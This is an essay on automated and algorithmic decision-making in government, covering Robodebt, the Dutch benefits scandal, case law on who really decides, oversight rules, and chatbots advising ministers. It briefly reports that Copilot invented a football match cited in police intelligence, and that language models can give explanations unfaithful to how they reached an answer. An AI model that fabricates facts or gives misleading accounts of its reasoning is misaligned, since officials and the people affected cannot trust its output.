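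The usual remedy is to add a human reviewer. Under Robodebt, a caseworker who could demand payslips and refuse to use an average would have prevented many false debts. In the Netherlands, a careful reviewer might find that a parent had made only a small mistake and still have to ask for all the money back, so that programme also needed a different rule.

Neither programme needed advanced AI. Robodebt's central calculation was simple division, and the Dutch model ranked applications for people to check. Ministers, officials and judges kept formal authority throughout and made most of the serious mistakes.

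Warnings in the Netherlands had little more effect than those in Australia. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that it had wronged the families who used the childminding agency and should compensate them. The Dutch National Ombudsman also called for compensation that year. The government did not resign over the affair until January 2021. In both countries, people inside and outside the administration had identified the problem years before those in charge acted. Some had not received the warning, and others had carried on despite it.

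### After the inquiries

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed that agencies tell people when they automate decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian government accepted 56 of the commission's recommendations at least in principle, according to Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*.

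Progress on transparency seems to have been slow. In October 2026 Australia's ombudsman criticised a tool that determines how much home care older people receive. Assessors enter the data but cannot change the result, even if they think it clinically wrong, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. The ombudsman also found that the agency responsible had not implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations on transparency. The legal scholar Terry Carney, whose tribunal rulings had challenged Robodebt, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the procedural reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

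Looking back on 2023, the Dutch data protection authority saw hardly any improvement since parliament's inquiry, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In May 2026 a state commission urged the government to stop large-scale data-driven fraud profiling, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

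### Why failures are a biased sample

Governments hold inquiries into programmes that go badly wrong, but not into those that work, such as a benefits system that pays people correctly. Niu, who also draws on public inquiries, uses such cases to illustrate a mechanism and does not treat them as a representative sample.

Inquiries into failed programmes alone cannot show whether ignoring warnings predicts failure, because they do not cover how often officials ignored warnings in programmes that succeeded. Suppose a government runs 100 automated programmes, 10 of them fail, and inquiries find that officials had ignored a serious warning in nine of the 10. If officials had also ignored such a warning in nine of the 90 successful programmes, then half of the programmes with ignored warnings failed, compared with about 1% of the rest. But if they had ignored such a warning in 81 of the 90, the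 failure rate would be 10% with or without an ignored warning.

Inquiries are much better at showing how real authority shifted in a particular programme than at showing how often this happens. They can also disprove general claims. Robodebt alone refutes the idea that Cabinet necessarily controls the programmes it approves.

Hindsight affects the testimony too. Once everyone knows a scheme was unlawful, an early doubt looks like an obvious warning, although at the time it may have been one of many objections that busy officials heard. Witnesses who took part have reasons to remember knowing less than they did, and those who objected may remember objecting more clearly than they did. The Royal Commission rejected parts of several senior witnesses' evidence, including Morrison's. It also cautioned that the employees it heard from might not be typical of the staff.

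Documents from the time are a good safeguard, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reports that the Australian government gave it more than 958,000. By comparing successive drafts of the Cabinet submission, the commission saw that the word "averaging" had been removed. But officials do not write everything down. The two departments kept no minutes when they first discussed the proposal in October 2014, so the commission had to rely partly on what people remembered about eight years later.

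## Statutes and court rulings on who made the decision

Inquiries try to find out who shaped a programme in practice, while courts usually start with who had the legal right to decide and often don't need to go further. But some legal tests also depend on whether the person with that right actually used it.

### Putting a computer's decision in an official's name

Section 6A of Australia's *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* lets the secretary who heads the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which the law then treats as the secretary's own. A similar section of the *National Health Act 1953* puts such programs "under the Secretary's control", and the Migration Act has had its own version since 2001, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins 2018) cites a count of 29 such provisions covering 11 federal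 agencies.

These provisions treat the program's decision as the secretary's, but they settle little else. The secretary need not know that the program has acted, and a secretary who cannot check its output has mainly formal control. Attributing a decision to the secretary also does not make it lawful. The debts that Robodebt calculated by averaging income had no legal basis, regardless of who raised them.

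Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make the Secretary of State's decisions. If a contractor may make a decision for the Secretary of State, a computer that the contractor runs may also make it.

People affected by these laws may not know that an agency is using them to automate decisions. In October 2025 Australia's information commissioner reviewed the websites of 23 federal agencies with statutory power to automate decisions. Only 17% disclosed on their official publication pages that they used this power, and none had published a policy on its use, according to Mondaq's *Automated decision-making and public reporting*. Some of the others may not have used it.

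Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits this and the law leaves the authority no discretion or room for judgment. With such permission, an authority could automate the payment of a fixed sum for each child under 18, but not a decision left to an official's discretion, such as whether to waive a debt in special circumstances.

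Germany's limit is sensible because an official who must apply a fixed rule to agreed facts has little real authority to lose. But the facts may be wrong. Calculating a debt from someone's fortnightly earnings involves no discretion, so the limit would not by itself have stopped Robodebt from using the wrong earnings. Section 35a also does not cover tax and social security, which have separate and looser provisions.

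In Australia, a 2026 bill on disability support would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Two other bills would limit automation. Assessors cannot override the tool used in aged care, and the Senate has passed a bill to make it support their judgment instead of replacing it. The lower house had yet to pass that bill when iTnews reported. The other bill, which the independent member Kate Chaney introduced in September 2026, would generally ban automating discretionary judgments, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

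### A letter that nobody had decided to send

In 2014 an Australian taxpayer named Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. After some phone calls, an official typed details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that the official never read. The letter stated that the office would accept A$839,115.43, including interest, if he paid by 30 January 2015. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time, but the office then told him he still owed interest.

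The Federal Court of Australia ruled two to one for the tax office in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority held that a decision normally involves both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the official had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had the formal authority to waive that much interest but thought he did not.

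Justice Kerr, dissenting, argued that the legal concept of a decision has to change as agencies change how they make decisions. Kerr would have asked whether the official was doing the agency's normal work and whether people outside the agency would take the result for a decision. On this view, Pintarich's case was no different from one in which an official signs a mistyped copy of a letter they dictated without checking it.

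The majority's test depends on whether anybody actually made up their mind, whatever the paperwork says, which makes it partly a test of real authority. Yet it helped the agency, which could disown a letter its own system had sent. Kerr's approach seems fairer, because an agency that saves money by automating its letters is better placed than the recipient to prevent mistakes. The majority expected such cases to be rare. Huggins doubts this, given how many agencies now automate decisions, and regrets that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

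The ruling matters most where an agency automates without a provision like section 6A, because under that section a computer's decision counts even if nobody has thought about it. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, argues that public law by default gives statutory powers to a human being who bears political and social responsibility. On this view, lawyers should doubt that agencies can automate those powers until the systems meet public law's standards, such as giving clear reasons.

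A government can also fail to recover money because no official decided to pay it. Between 2012 and 2015, Denmark's tax authority paid 4,170 claims for refunds of dividend tax, worth about £1.4 billion, and later sued in England, alleging fraud. It had to prove it had relied on false statements in the claims. Its largely automated system had processed claims that arrived in the correct form, and the court dismissed the case, according to Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026). The Court of Appeal will hear the authority's appeal in March 2027.

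The law firm Dechert concludes that an organisation could still prove reliance by showing that it built its system to depend on particular information being true. Reliance would then be judged by the designers' thinking, which fits the view that people hold whatever authority an algorithm seems to have.

### Handing the decision to somebody else

British courts have long allowed officials to make a minister's decisions. In *Carltona* (1943), a wartime case about a requisitioned factory, the Court of Appeal accepted that ministers could not personally make every decision the law assigns to them. An official's decision therefore counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers for it in Parliament.

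Butler (2025) argues in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* that the law on delegation developed to suit the government machinery of the 1940s. It was supposed to keep discretion with the proper decision-maker, but it has come to allow a great deal of delegation. Butler concludes that the law faces serious challenges in accommodating algorithms.

British courts sometimes consider who actually made a decision, not just who signed it. In *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to extract minerals from farmland under his policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that belonged to the housing minister. A caseworker with discretion who refuses every claim with a high risk score is in much the same position. Kazim and Tomlinson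 (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, cite *Lavender* when they suggest that unreflectively following a system's prompts could be "fettering", which means unlawfully restricting one's own discretion.

In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a U.S. federal appeals court reviewed a decision by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to let state regulators settle some questions about rival phone companies' access to networks. The court held that an agency may usually delegate decisions to its own staff, but needs authority from Congress to delegate them to outsiders. Outsiders may supply facts and advice, as long as the agency does not rubber-stamp their decisions.

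In practice, formal authority can be enough to satisfy this rule, even though it sounds like a ban on giving away real authority. A private company estimates each quarter how much money a federal telecoms subsidy fund will need, and its projections take effect unless the FCC acts within 14 days. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), reasoning that the company advises and the FCC has the final say. An agency could try the same defense for software whose decisions take effect unless an official intervenes.

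It is less clear whether a supplier's software counts as an outsider. A 2017 post on Oxford Law Blogs argues that existing law lets US agencies use machine learning for the same reasons that it has long let them use machines to weigh and measure things. The comparison works for a tool that estimates a quantity, but less well if the supplier also chooses the cut-off for refusing a claim, because the cut-off sets a policy about whom to refuse and a set of scales does not.

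*Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell 2021) describes the choice between binding and non-binding algorithms as shifting control inside US agencies. If the algorithm is binding, the agency needs fewer front-line officials, but its leaders must manage data specialists whose work they may understand even less. If it is non-binding, leaders must decide when staff may override it without bringing back the inconsistency it was meant to remove. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho 2019) warns that badly managed tools can also erode an agency's human expertise.

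Software can limit what a court can review even when an official makes the decision. American disability examiners must use a program called eCAT, which takes them through a fixed series of screens and produces the agency's official explanation. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* points out that if mandatory software keeps an examiner from pursuing a line of analysis, that analysis does not appear in the record the court reviews. The judges then have no reason to ask why the examiner did not pursue it.

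In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court came close to asking whether a risk score had influenced a sentence. It allowed judges to consider such a score at sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. The trial judge had stated that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. Comparing the sentence with the one he would have given without the score is the right test, but the judge's own word is weak evidence. In Green and Chen's experiment, people did not seem to notice that a score had changed how they weighed risk.

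### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions if the person explicitly consents, if they are necessary for a contract, or if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. An organisation might try to avoid the article by having an employee approve each result.

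In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies that produce scores to argue that only their clients make decisions. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only general information and maintained that its clients made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

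The court was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result.

The bank, not SCHUFA, had the right to grant or refuse the loan, but the court examined how far the bank's choice depended on SCHUFA's output. This is a test of real authority, although the court did not use the term.

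But a court applying the test can easily mistake the rate at which decisions agree with the score for the score's influence. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If it would have refused only 15 of them if they had had good scores, the score's influence is 80 percentage points, and whoever produces the score has most of the real authority over those loans. If the bank would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their debts, the influence is only 5 points. The German court that referred the SCHUFA case had noted that low scores led to refusal in almost all cases, but that agreement rate is consistent with both examples.

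The difference between agreeing with an algorithm and relying on it would matter in a case against a public agency. Swedish employment caseworkers often agreed with their algorithm, which could look like strong reliance, although chance could explain most of the agreement. An agency could show how much its staff relied on a score by hiding the score from them in a random sample of cases, as in the Fribourg trial.

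Later the same month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the SCHUFA test to a public agency's software that sorted job seekers by their prospects of finding work. The court sent the case back to a lower court to examine how far the software's result determined what advisers did, so the advisers' formal right to decide did not settle the case.

The EU had not loosened these restrictions by May 2026, at least for recruitment, according to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026). In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed rewording Article 22. Its draft keeps the three exceptions but makes clear that an organisation may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This change would help banks more than benefits agencies, which usually depend on the exception for decisions authorised by law.

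### The gap in British law

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits fully automated decisions more widely than before, except where they use especially sensitive data such as health records. But since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required safeguards (Huq 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). People have a right to be told about a significant automated decision, to make representations, to get a human to intervene and to contest the result.

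None of these safeguards applies if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI strongly influenced it. The data protection regulator, the ICO, counts a recruiter as meaningfully involved in one example from *Meaningful human involvement*. A tool ranks candidates by their interview answers, and the recruiter then reads the scores, the answers and other material such as CVs before making the final choice.

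That seems right for a recruiter who works this carefully. But under the rule the safeguards apply either fully or not at all, even though a ranking can influence a recruiter a little or a lot. The recruiter could read everything and still give the ranking too much weight, and the candidate would have none of the Article 22C rights.

DWP is testing a model that chooses which Universal Credit claims its staff should review. It has promised that staff will always make the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. If their involvement is meaningful, Article 22C will not cover those decisions. It could cover the model's choice of claims to review only if that choice itself counted as a significant decision. This matters to many people because only 21% of such reviews find a payment error, according to Administrative Fairness Lab research cited by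 IBTimes UK.

Huq argues that an older rule of English law can fill part of the gap. The rule comes from a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools, but after an election the new council decided to keep them. It had little time to select pupils, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education minister judged the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

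The minister lost in the House of Lords, which was then the highest court. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

Butler uses the term "augmented decision-making" for systems in which AI assists an official. Huq argues that the duty to inquire should then cover the tool as well as the facts of the case. The authority should find out whether the system is suitable and reliable, and the more it relies on the output, the more it should ask. An authority that treats a fraud score as a minor clue might need to know only roughly how accurate the score is. One that refuses most high-scoring claims would need to know how often such claims are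 honest.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the duty addresses the ignorance that leads to rubber-stamping. It also avoids arguments about whether a human was involved, because human involvement is assumed and the test is what the authority knew.

The duty is fairly weak, though. Huq notes that the authority itself chooses what to investigate and how far to go. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough and the missing information was so important that the decision was irrational without it. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is strict enough and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because information about a tool's reliability becomes central once an authority relies heavily on it. Huq's view is plausible but leaves a lot to individual judges.

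Whether a court upholds a decision may depend heavily on how central the algorithm's output was to it, as a recent police decision illustrates. In November 2025 West Midlands Police banned fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. According to Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar*, an official interim report found that the force's intelligence referred to an earlier match that never happened, which Microsoft's Copilot had made up. Checking a fixture list would have exposed the error. But the match was one detail in a larger dossier, so a court might have let the ban stand if this were the only flaw.

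Proof is another obstacle. Kazim and Tomlinson explain that a claimant has an easier case if the official visibly ignored something relevant, because the court need not ask whether automation bias was the cause. Showing that staff have gradually become too dependent on a tool is much harder. The best evidence would be records of how often staff depart from the tool's advice, but the government may not collect these records in enough detail, or publish them. Winning may also change little, since an authority that loses on this ground can usually make better inquiries and reach the same decision again.

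### Rules that require human oversight

Other rules tell agencies in advance what part people must play.

| Rule | What it covers | What people must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk uses, including eligibility for public benefits | Understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and be able to reject its output or stop it | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, under a package that postpones the original date of 2 August 2026 |
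| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal systems that make or support administrative decisions | Make the final decision at the higher two of four impact levels | In force since 2019 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects | Oversee the system, with suitable training, and offer a way to appeal | Issued in April 2025, with a year to comply |

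The AI Act requires the company that builds a system to make oversight possible, and the agency that uses it to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act also entitles people to an explanation of the part that a high-risk system played in a decision with significant effects on them, even if an official made the decision. Article 22C gives British claimants no such right.

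Canada's directive requires more human involvement when the stakes are higher. An agency fills in an impact assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. The system may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. These rules are easy to administer, but someone who approves every recommendation would satisfy the requirement for a human decision.

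The American memorandum's phrase "principal basis" resembles the SCHUFA test. The memorandum can apply whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't escape its requirements just by having an official sign the decision. But both the memorandum and the Canadian directive are a government's instructions to its own agencies, so a later government can withdraw them without passing a law.

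In November 2026, Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. China's account of talks between Presidents Trump and Xi included a similar commitment. Detailed rules like these still have to define what control means.

### Whether oversight rules correct anything

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that the policies mistakenly rely on officials to notice and correct an algorithm's errors. Most of the evidence suggests that officials do this badly. Agencies can then use the promise of oversight to justify tools they would otherwise struggle to defend. When something goes wrong, the blame may fall on a front-line official who had little chance of preventing it.

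An experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) supports the part about justification. Participants made predictions with the help of either an algorithm or an equally accurate human. When they had to accept the recommendation unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, they chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often and were more confident in their predictions, but the predictions were less accurate. They also adjusted the algorithm's recommendations less often than the human's, although the two were almost identical. This is only indirect evidence about agencies choosing software, because the participants were choosing help for a task in an experiment.

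One reply is that Green's objection applies to weak oversight. In *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, recommends stronger oversight, in which whoever oversees a benefits system has actual power to monitor, change, suspend or end its use. It also recommends that agencies avoid AI where it does not suit the situation. A caseworker who can reject one result has much less power than such an overseer, as did the tribunal that could cancel Robodebt debts only one at a time.

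The evidence on overrides also gives Green's critics some support. Bail judges mostly made things worse by overriding their algorithm, but Colorado's child protection teams seem to have used their score well, so people can be useful overseers in some jobs. These mixed results make a blanket requirement for human oversight hard to defend, but they also count against dismissing oversight in general.

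Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to show, before adopting a tool, that an algorithm suits the decision and that there is evidence its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the agency's case. This is more demanding than writing "a human makes the final decision" into a policy, and probably too slow for every minor tool. For tools that affect benefits or liberty, it would be reasonable to require a trial like Colorado's.

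Some people value human involvement for reasons other than accuracy, such as dignity or legitimacy. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, in *Strange Loops*, separate these reasons from the question of whether the mere appearance of human involvement matters. If a claimant values being heard by a person, an official who signs without reading the file provides only the appearance of that, and the claimant may decide not to appeal because they believe somebody has already considered their arguments.

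### Limited delegation with review

Another reply to Green is that overseers need not be able to redo the work they oversee. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that legislatures and courts already oversee agencies that know far more than they do and that may have drifted from their original purpose. Caputo writes about using AI to help govern AI, but the argument applies to other public decisions too.

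In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially clear when it hands over major questions. Courts check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, even if they cannot tell whether it reached the best answer. The public can usually comment on proposed rules, which brings in local knowledge the agency may lack.

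Caputo suggests delegating to AI in a similar way, for limited purposes and under clear instructions, with reasons given and a chance to object. In one example, an AI proposes a threshold for when a company must carry out a full risk evaluation, and an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal. A benefits agency could have an AI propose the cut-off for sending claims to review. The agency would then publish the expected error rates, invite comments and leave the choice to a named official.

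This places stricter requirements on the single decision about the cut-off, where much of the real authority lies, and looser ones on the thousands of decisions about individual claims. An official who sets the cut-off once a year also has more time to study that choice than a caseworker has for each file.

Courts try to make agencies give their actual reasons instead of justifications invented afterwards, and they can examine documents from the time. This demand for reasons is the weak point when an agency uses a language model, because the model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it produced its answer. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings and its written reasoning will eventually reveal more about an AI than anyone can learn about a human official. Until then, an agency can test a model's stated reasons by changing the facts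 cited in them and seeing whether the answer changes.

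## Studies of authority among ministers, departments, front-line staff and suppliers

A rule can require a named official to choose a cut-off, but it can't ensure that the official knows enough to choose well. Whether the official does depends on how ministers, departments, local offices and suppliers divide the work. Researchers study this division mainly through interviews, internal documents and staffing records. These sources can show who controls a step in a decision, but they seldom measure influence as an experiment does.

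Few studies apply the distinction between formal and real authority directly to AI in government. Niu comes closest and suggests some signs that control is passing to whoever prepares the papers: the evidence behind a decision becomes harder to trace, fewer options reach the person who decides, and staff have fewer ways to object. An auditor could look for most of these signs in a department's records. Park similarly argues that, in organisations generally, a system that proposes the options can gain real authority even if managers still sign off.

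### From caseworkers to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, is the best-known account of how discretion shifts when an office computerises. It describes three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet citizens and have a good deal of freedom in applying the rules. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they still handle cases but follow questions and decision trees on a computer. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the cases, as it already did for Dutch student grants and traffic fines. The remaining staff build the system, manage it or help the public use it.

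In the system-level stage, system designers exercise the discretion that caseworkers used to have. Suppose a law pays a higher grant to students who live away from home. Someone has to decide whether this includes a student who spends half of each week with their parents. A designer decides this once, in code, for every student, instead of leaving caseworkers to decide each case. Bovens and Zouridis worried that designers were in effect making law without the checks that apply to legislators.

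Canada's system for sorting visitor visa applications is a good test of this account. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the immigration department's impact assessment and an outside technical review with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The software sorts applications by complexity and can find a straightforward applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse one. After the software finds someone eligible, an officer checks whether there is another reason to keep the person out, and can reconsider eligibility if something turns up.

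According to the assessment, officers don't know the sorting rules or see the software's analysis. This keeps them from deferring to the analysis, as with the British advances model, but it also makes the rules hard for them to correct. An officer who noticed a run of weak applications would not know which rule to question. Designers therefore have most of the real authority over easy findings of eligibility, as Bovens and Zouridis would expect. Officers seem to keep it over refusals, so one visa office can be at two of Bovens and Zouridis's stages at once.

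The model is a decision tree, a series of questions that the software derives from past data, not just from the designers' own idea of a good application. Refusals made up a relatively small part of that data, so the tree was presumably based on officers' earlier decisions. If so, the officers' judgment, including any prejudice, still affects cases they no longer decide. The technical review supported retraining the model every three months. If the new data include applicants whom the software found eligible, the model will be trained partly on its own decisions.

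The reviewers also recommended trying more complex models. The department kept decision trees because they are easier to explain, which also makes it easier for managers to check the designers' work.

Officers' control over refusals may be weaker than the assessment suggests. Since 2018 the department has also used Chinook, a Microsoft Excel-based tool that summarizes applications. The department maintains that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. Immigration lawyers have complained that some officers relied on its summaries without reading the full file, and used standard wording to refuse people. If a summary left out a bank letter, an officer could refuse the applicant for lack of money without knowing the letter existed. Chinook's designers would then have influenced the refusal, even though the rules for automated decisions might not apply to the tool.

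The department rated the sorting system's effect on people's rights as "little to no impact". On Reddit, one person said a friend with C$1,500 for a four-hour stopover was refused a transit visa for insufficient funds. Another reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. These posts show how little applicants understand about decisions, but not whether the software caused any refusal or delay. Only about 5% of the posts that Das and colleagues collected were in the groups they analysed, and people with bad experiences may be more likely to post.

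### An intelligent centre and local delivery

Bovens and Zouridis mainly asked who holds discretion within an agency. Dunleavy and Margetts (2023), in *Data science, artificial intelligence and the third wave of digital era governance*, ask which tasks each level of government will perform. Older bureaucracies discarded most of the information they gathered, because officials had to reduce a long interview to a few boxes on a form. Cheap storage and machine learning let agencies keep the whole record and analyse it later for purposes nobody had foreseen.

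Dunleavy and Margetts argue that this pushes each area of policy towards an "intelligent centre" with devolved delivery. A national agency would pool the data, employ the scarce specialists and build each digital service once. Local bodies would do the work that requires meeting people or being physically present, because they know their area better. Dunleavy and Margetts compare this arrangement to companies such as Amazon, which plan deliveries centrally and organise the last mile locally.

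Dunleavy and Margetts make an argument about pressures and productivity, and they don't measure where authority has gone. They accept that constitutions and laws can block such changes and that information technology has always pushed towards both centralisation and decentralisation. A computer network helps headquarters supervise more people, but a good database lets local staff solve problems they once had to refer to headquarters.

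The Canadian system fits the first half of the prediction, since the department built one model for applications from many countries. It fits the second half less well, because the officers' remaining work is judging difficult files, which need not involve meeting anyone. The British advances model divides work in much the same way, by how risky a case looks. The comparison with parcel firms is weak here because couriers do not judge who should receive a parcel. An official who judges who should receive something can keep real authority even if the centre owns all the data.

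Fuller records can reduce that authority. An official who writes the only note of a meeting largely controls what superiors learn about it, and a video recording removes much of that control. But officials adapt to being recorded, so the centre may receive a complete record of a less candid conversation. Dunleavy and Margetts cite research finding that social workers spoke more carefully when clients recorded their conversations, and tended to push responsibility for decisions onto the client.

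Centralisation also leaves local staff less able to cope when something breaks. In spring 2023 Britain's electronic passport gates failed at several airports at once, affecting 60–80% of normal passport clearances.

### What suppliers control

The designers may work for a private company rather than the government. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, interviewed 16 people at three American public agencies about how they decide to build, buy or drop AI tools. One city agency had bought software that scored the condition of roads. A council member noticed that the scores favoured repairs in some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. When the city asked for an explanation, the company refused because the information was proprietary.

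The city still had the right to decide which roads to repair, but it couldn't find out whether the advice was sound. A city can insist on seeing the evidence first only if the contract requires the company to answer or the city can manage without the software.

Officials told Kawakami and colleagues that such contracts are hard to write. The city has to set its terms before the tool exists, so it may not know what information it will need. If the terms are too strict, the company can sell elsewhere. Suppliers also added AI features to older products through routine updates without telling the city, which then had to find out where it was using AI. Officials feared that a company could eventually have "a lock with the city", because no one on the city's staff would still understand how the service worked.

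These findings come from one city agency and rely heavily on one senior official, so they show how a supplier can gain control but not how often it happens. The interviewees suggested making suppliers partly liable for harm and letting agencies share supplier ratings. They also thought federal standards could help, because companies had already changed their products to match federal cybersecurity standards. Federal standards seem promising because a company can give up one city's business more easily than that of every buyer that follows the same standard.

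An agency that builds its own tools has to settle the same questions internally. One agency in the study developed a risk score for reports of child maltreatment but never used it, because a director doubted that it would have helped their own family. The director's formal authority was enough to overrule the designers.

Front-line staff had much less say. Managers asked some of them to try nearly finished tools, and one worker reported that colleagues ran the software without really assessing it. Front-line staff wanted to help decide what a model should predict and whether they could depart from it. Managers tended to attribute workers' doubts to ignorance about AI, but workers also had practical concerns, such as who would make sure everyone entered data consistently. Their limited say supports Bovens and Zouridis's account of designers gaining discretion. The concern about data entry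 also shows that designers depend on front-line staff, because a model can't work well if caseworkers record the facts differently.

### Language models in advice to ministers

Officials' influence over ministers has long depended on controlling what ministers read. In *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman report on AI in British government, a former senior civil servant says the civil service had a "monopoly on advice" in the 1990s. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, set out to end this monopoly in 2020 with a data science team in Downing Street that informed ministers directly. Its figures could be used to contradict a department's most senior official in front of the prime minister.

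Chatbots could give every minister a second source of advice. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* argues that a minister who can question a language model may be better able to challenge officials. But the minister may become attached to superficial talking points, and the staff who manage ministerial paperwork would find it harder to direct the minister's attention to what matters most.

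Making it easier for ministers to investigate could greatly reduce the number of decisions that officials settle, as it did in the worked example of Aghion and Tirole's model. But a minister who gets fluent, wrong answers may overrule her department just as often as one who gets correct answers, and make worse decisions.

Officials use the same tools to write advice, which can weaken the minister's control. The Institute for Government warns that a model's first draft may favour one political principle over another without making the trade-off visible. If the official doesn't notice, the minister may approve a choice that neither of them made deliberately. Junior officials learn a subject by gathering and summarising evidence, which is the work that language models do fastest. The Institute suggests reserving some of this work for junior officials because they will later need the expertise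 to check drafts.

These arguments are plausible, but there is little evidence about what politicians do with chatbots. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch collected examples from several countries in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, and Dunn interviewed dozens of officials, advisers, technologists and politicians, most of them anonymously. The table separates the use these sources report from the influence a reader might infer.

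| Case | Reported use | What remains unproven | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Kyle, then UK technology secretary | The government released seven ChatGPT prompts, including one about which podcasts to appear on | Any effect on policy | AlgorithmWatch |
| Karsten Wildberger, German digital minister | He told a newspaper he often uses a chatbot for one to two hours a day to structure his thoughts | Which of his decisions this affected | AlgorithmWatch |
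| Friedrich Merz, German chancellor | He described trying an AI tool on a pension bill and being astonished by its suggested wording | Whether the bill used any of it | AlgorithmWatch |
| UK Spending Review, June 2025 | The government used AI to analyse departments' bids for money | Whether any department got more or less as a result | Dunn |
| An act of the UK Parliament | Officials say it contains text from a language model | Whether the text changed what the law does | Dunn |
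| US tariffs, April 2025 | Several chatbots suggest a formula that produces the published rates | Whether officials got the formula from a chatbot | AlgorithmWatch |

If the reports are right, the two British government cases matter most, because they involve the text of a law and the division of public money. But an official may have checked every word of the draft, and the software that summarised the bids may not have affected the ministers' bargaining. Some of Dunn's sources also promote AI in government, so they have reason to present its role as important.

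It is hard to learn more through official channels. Wildberger's ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister, which contradicted what he had told the newspaper. The British government rejected broader requests for prompts as "vexatious". A minister's private conversation with a chatbot may therefore leave less of a public record than a meeting with a lobbyist, even if it has more influence.

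Redbox, the British government's own chatbot, had more than 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025, or about five messages per user. Average use was light, but a single message could have summarised the only evidence a minister saw, so usage figures don't show how much Redbox influenced decisions. By October the government was winding it down and departments were moving to products from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, so more of this advice now passes through software that the government did not configure.

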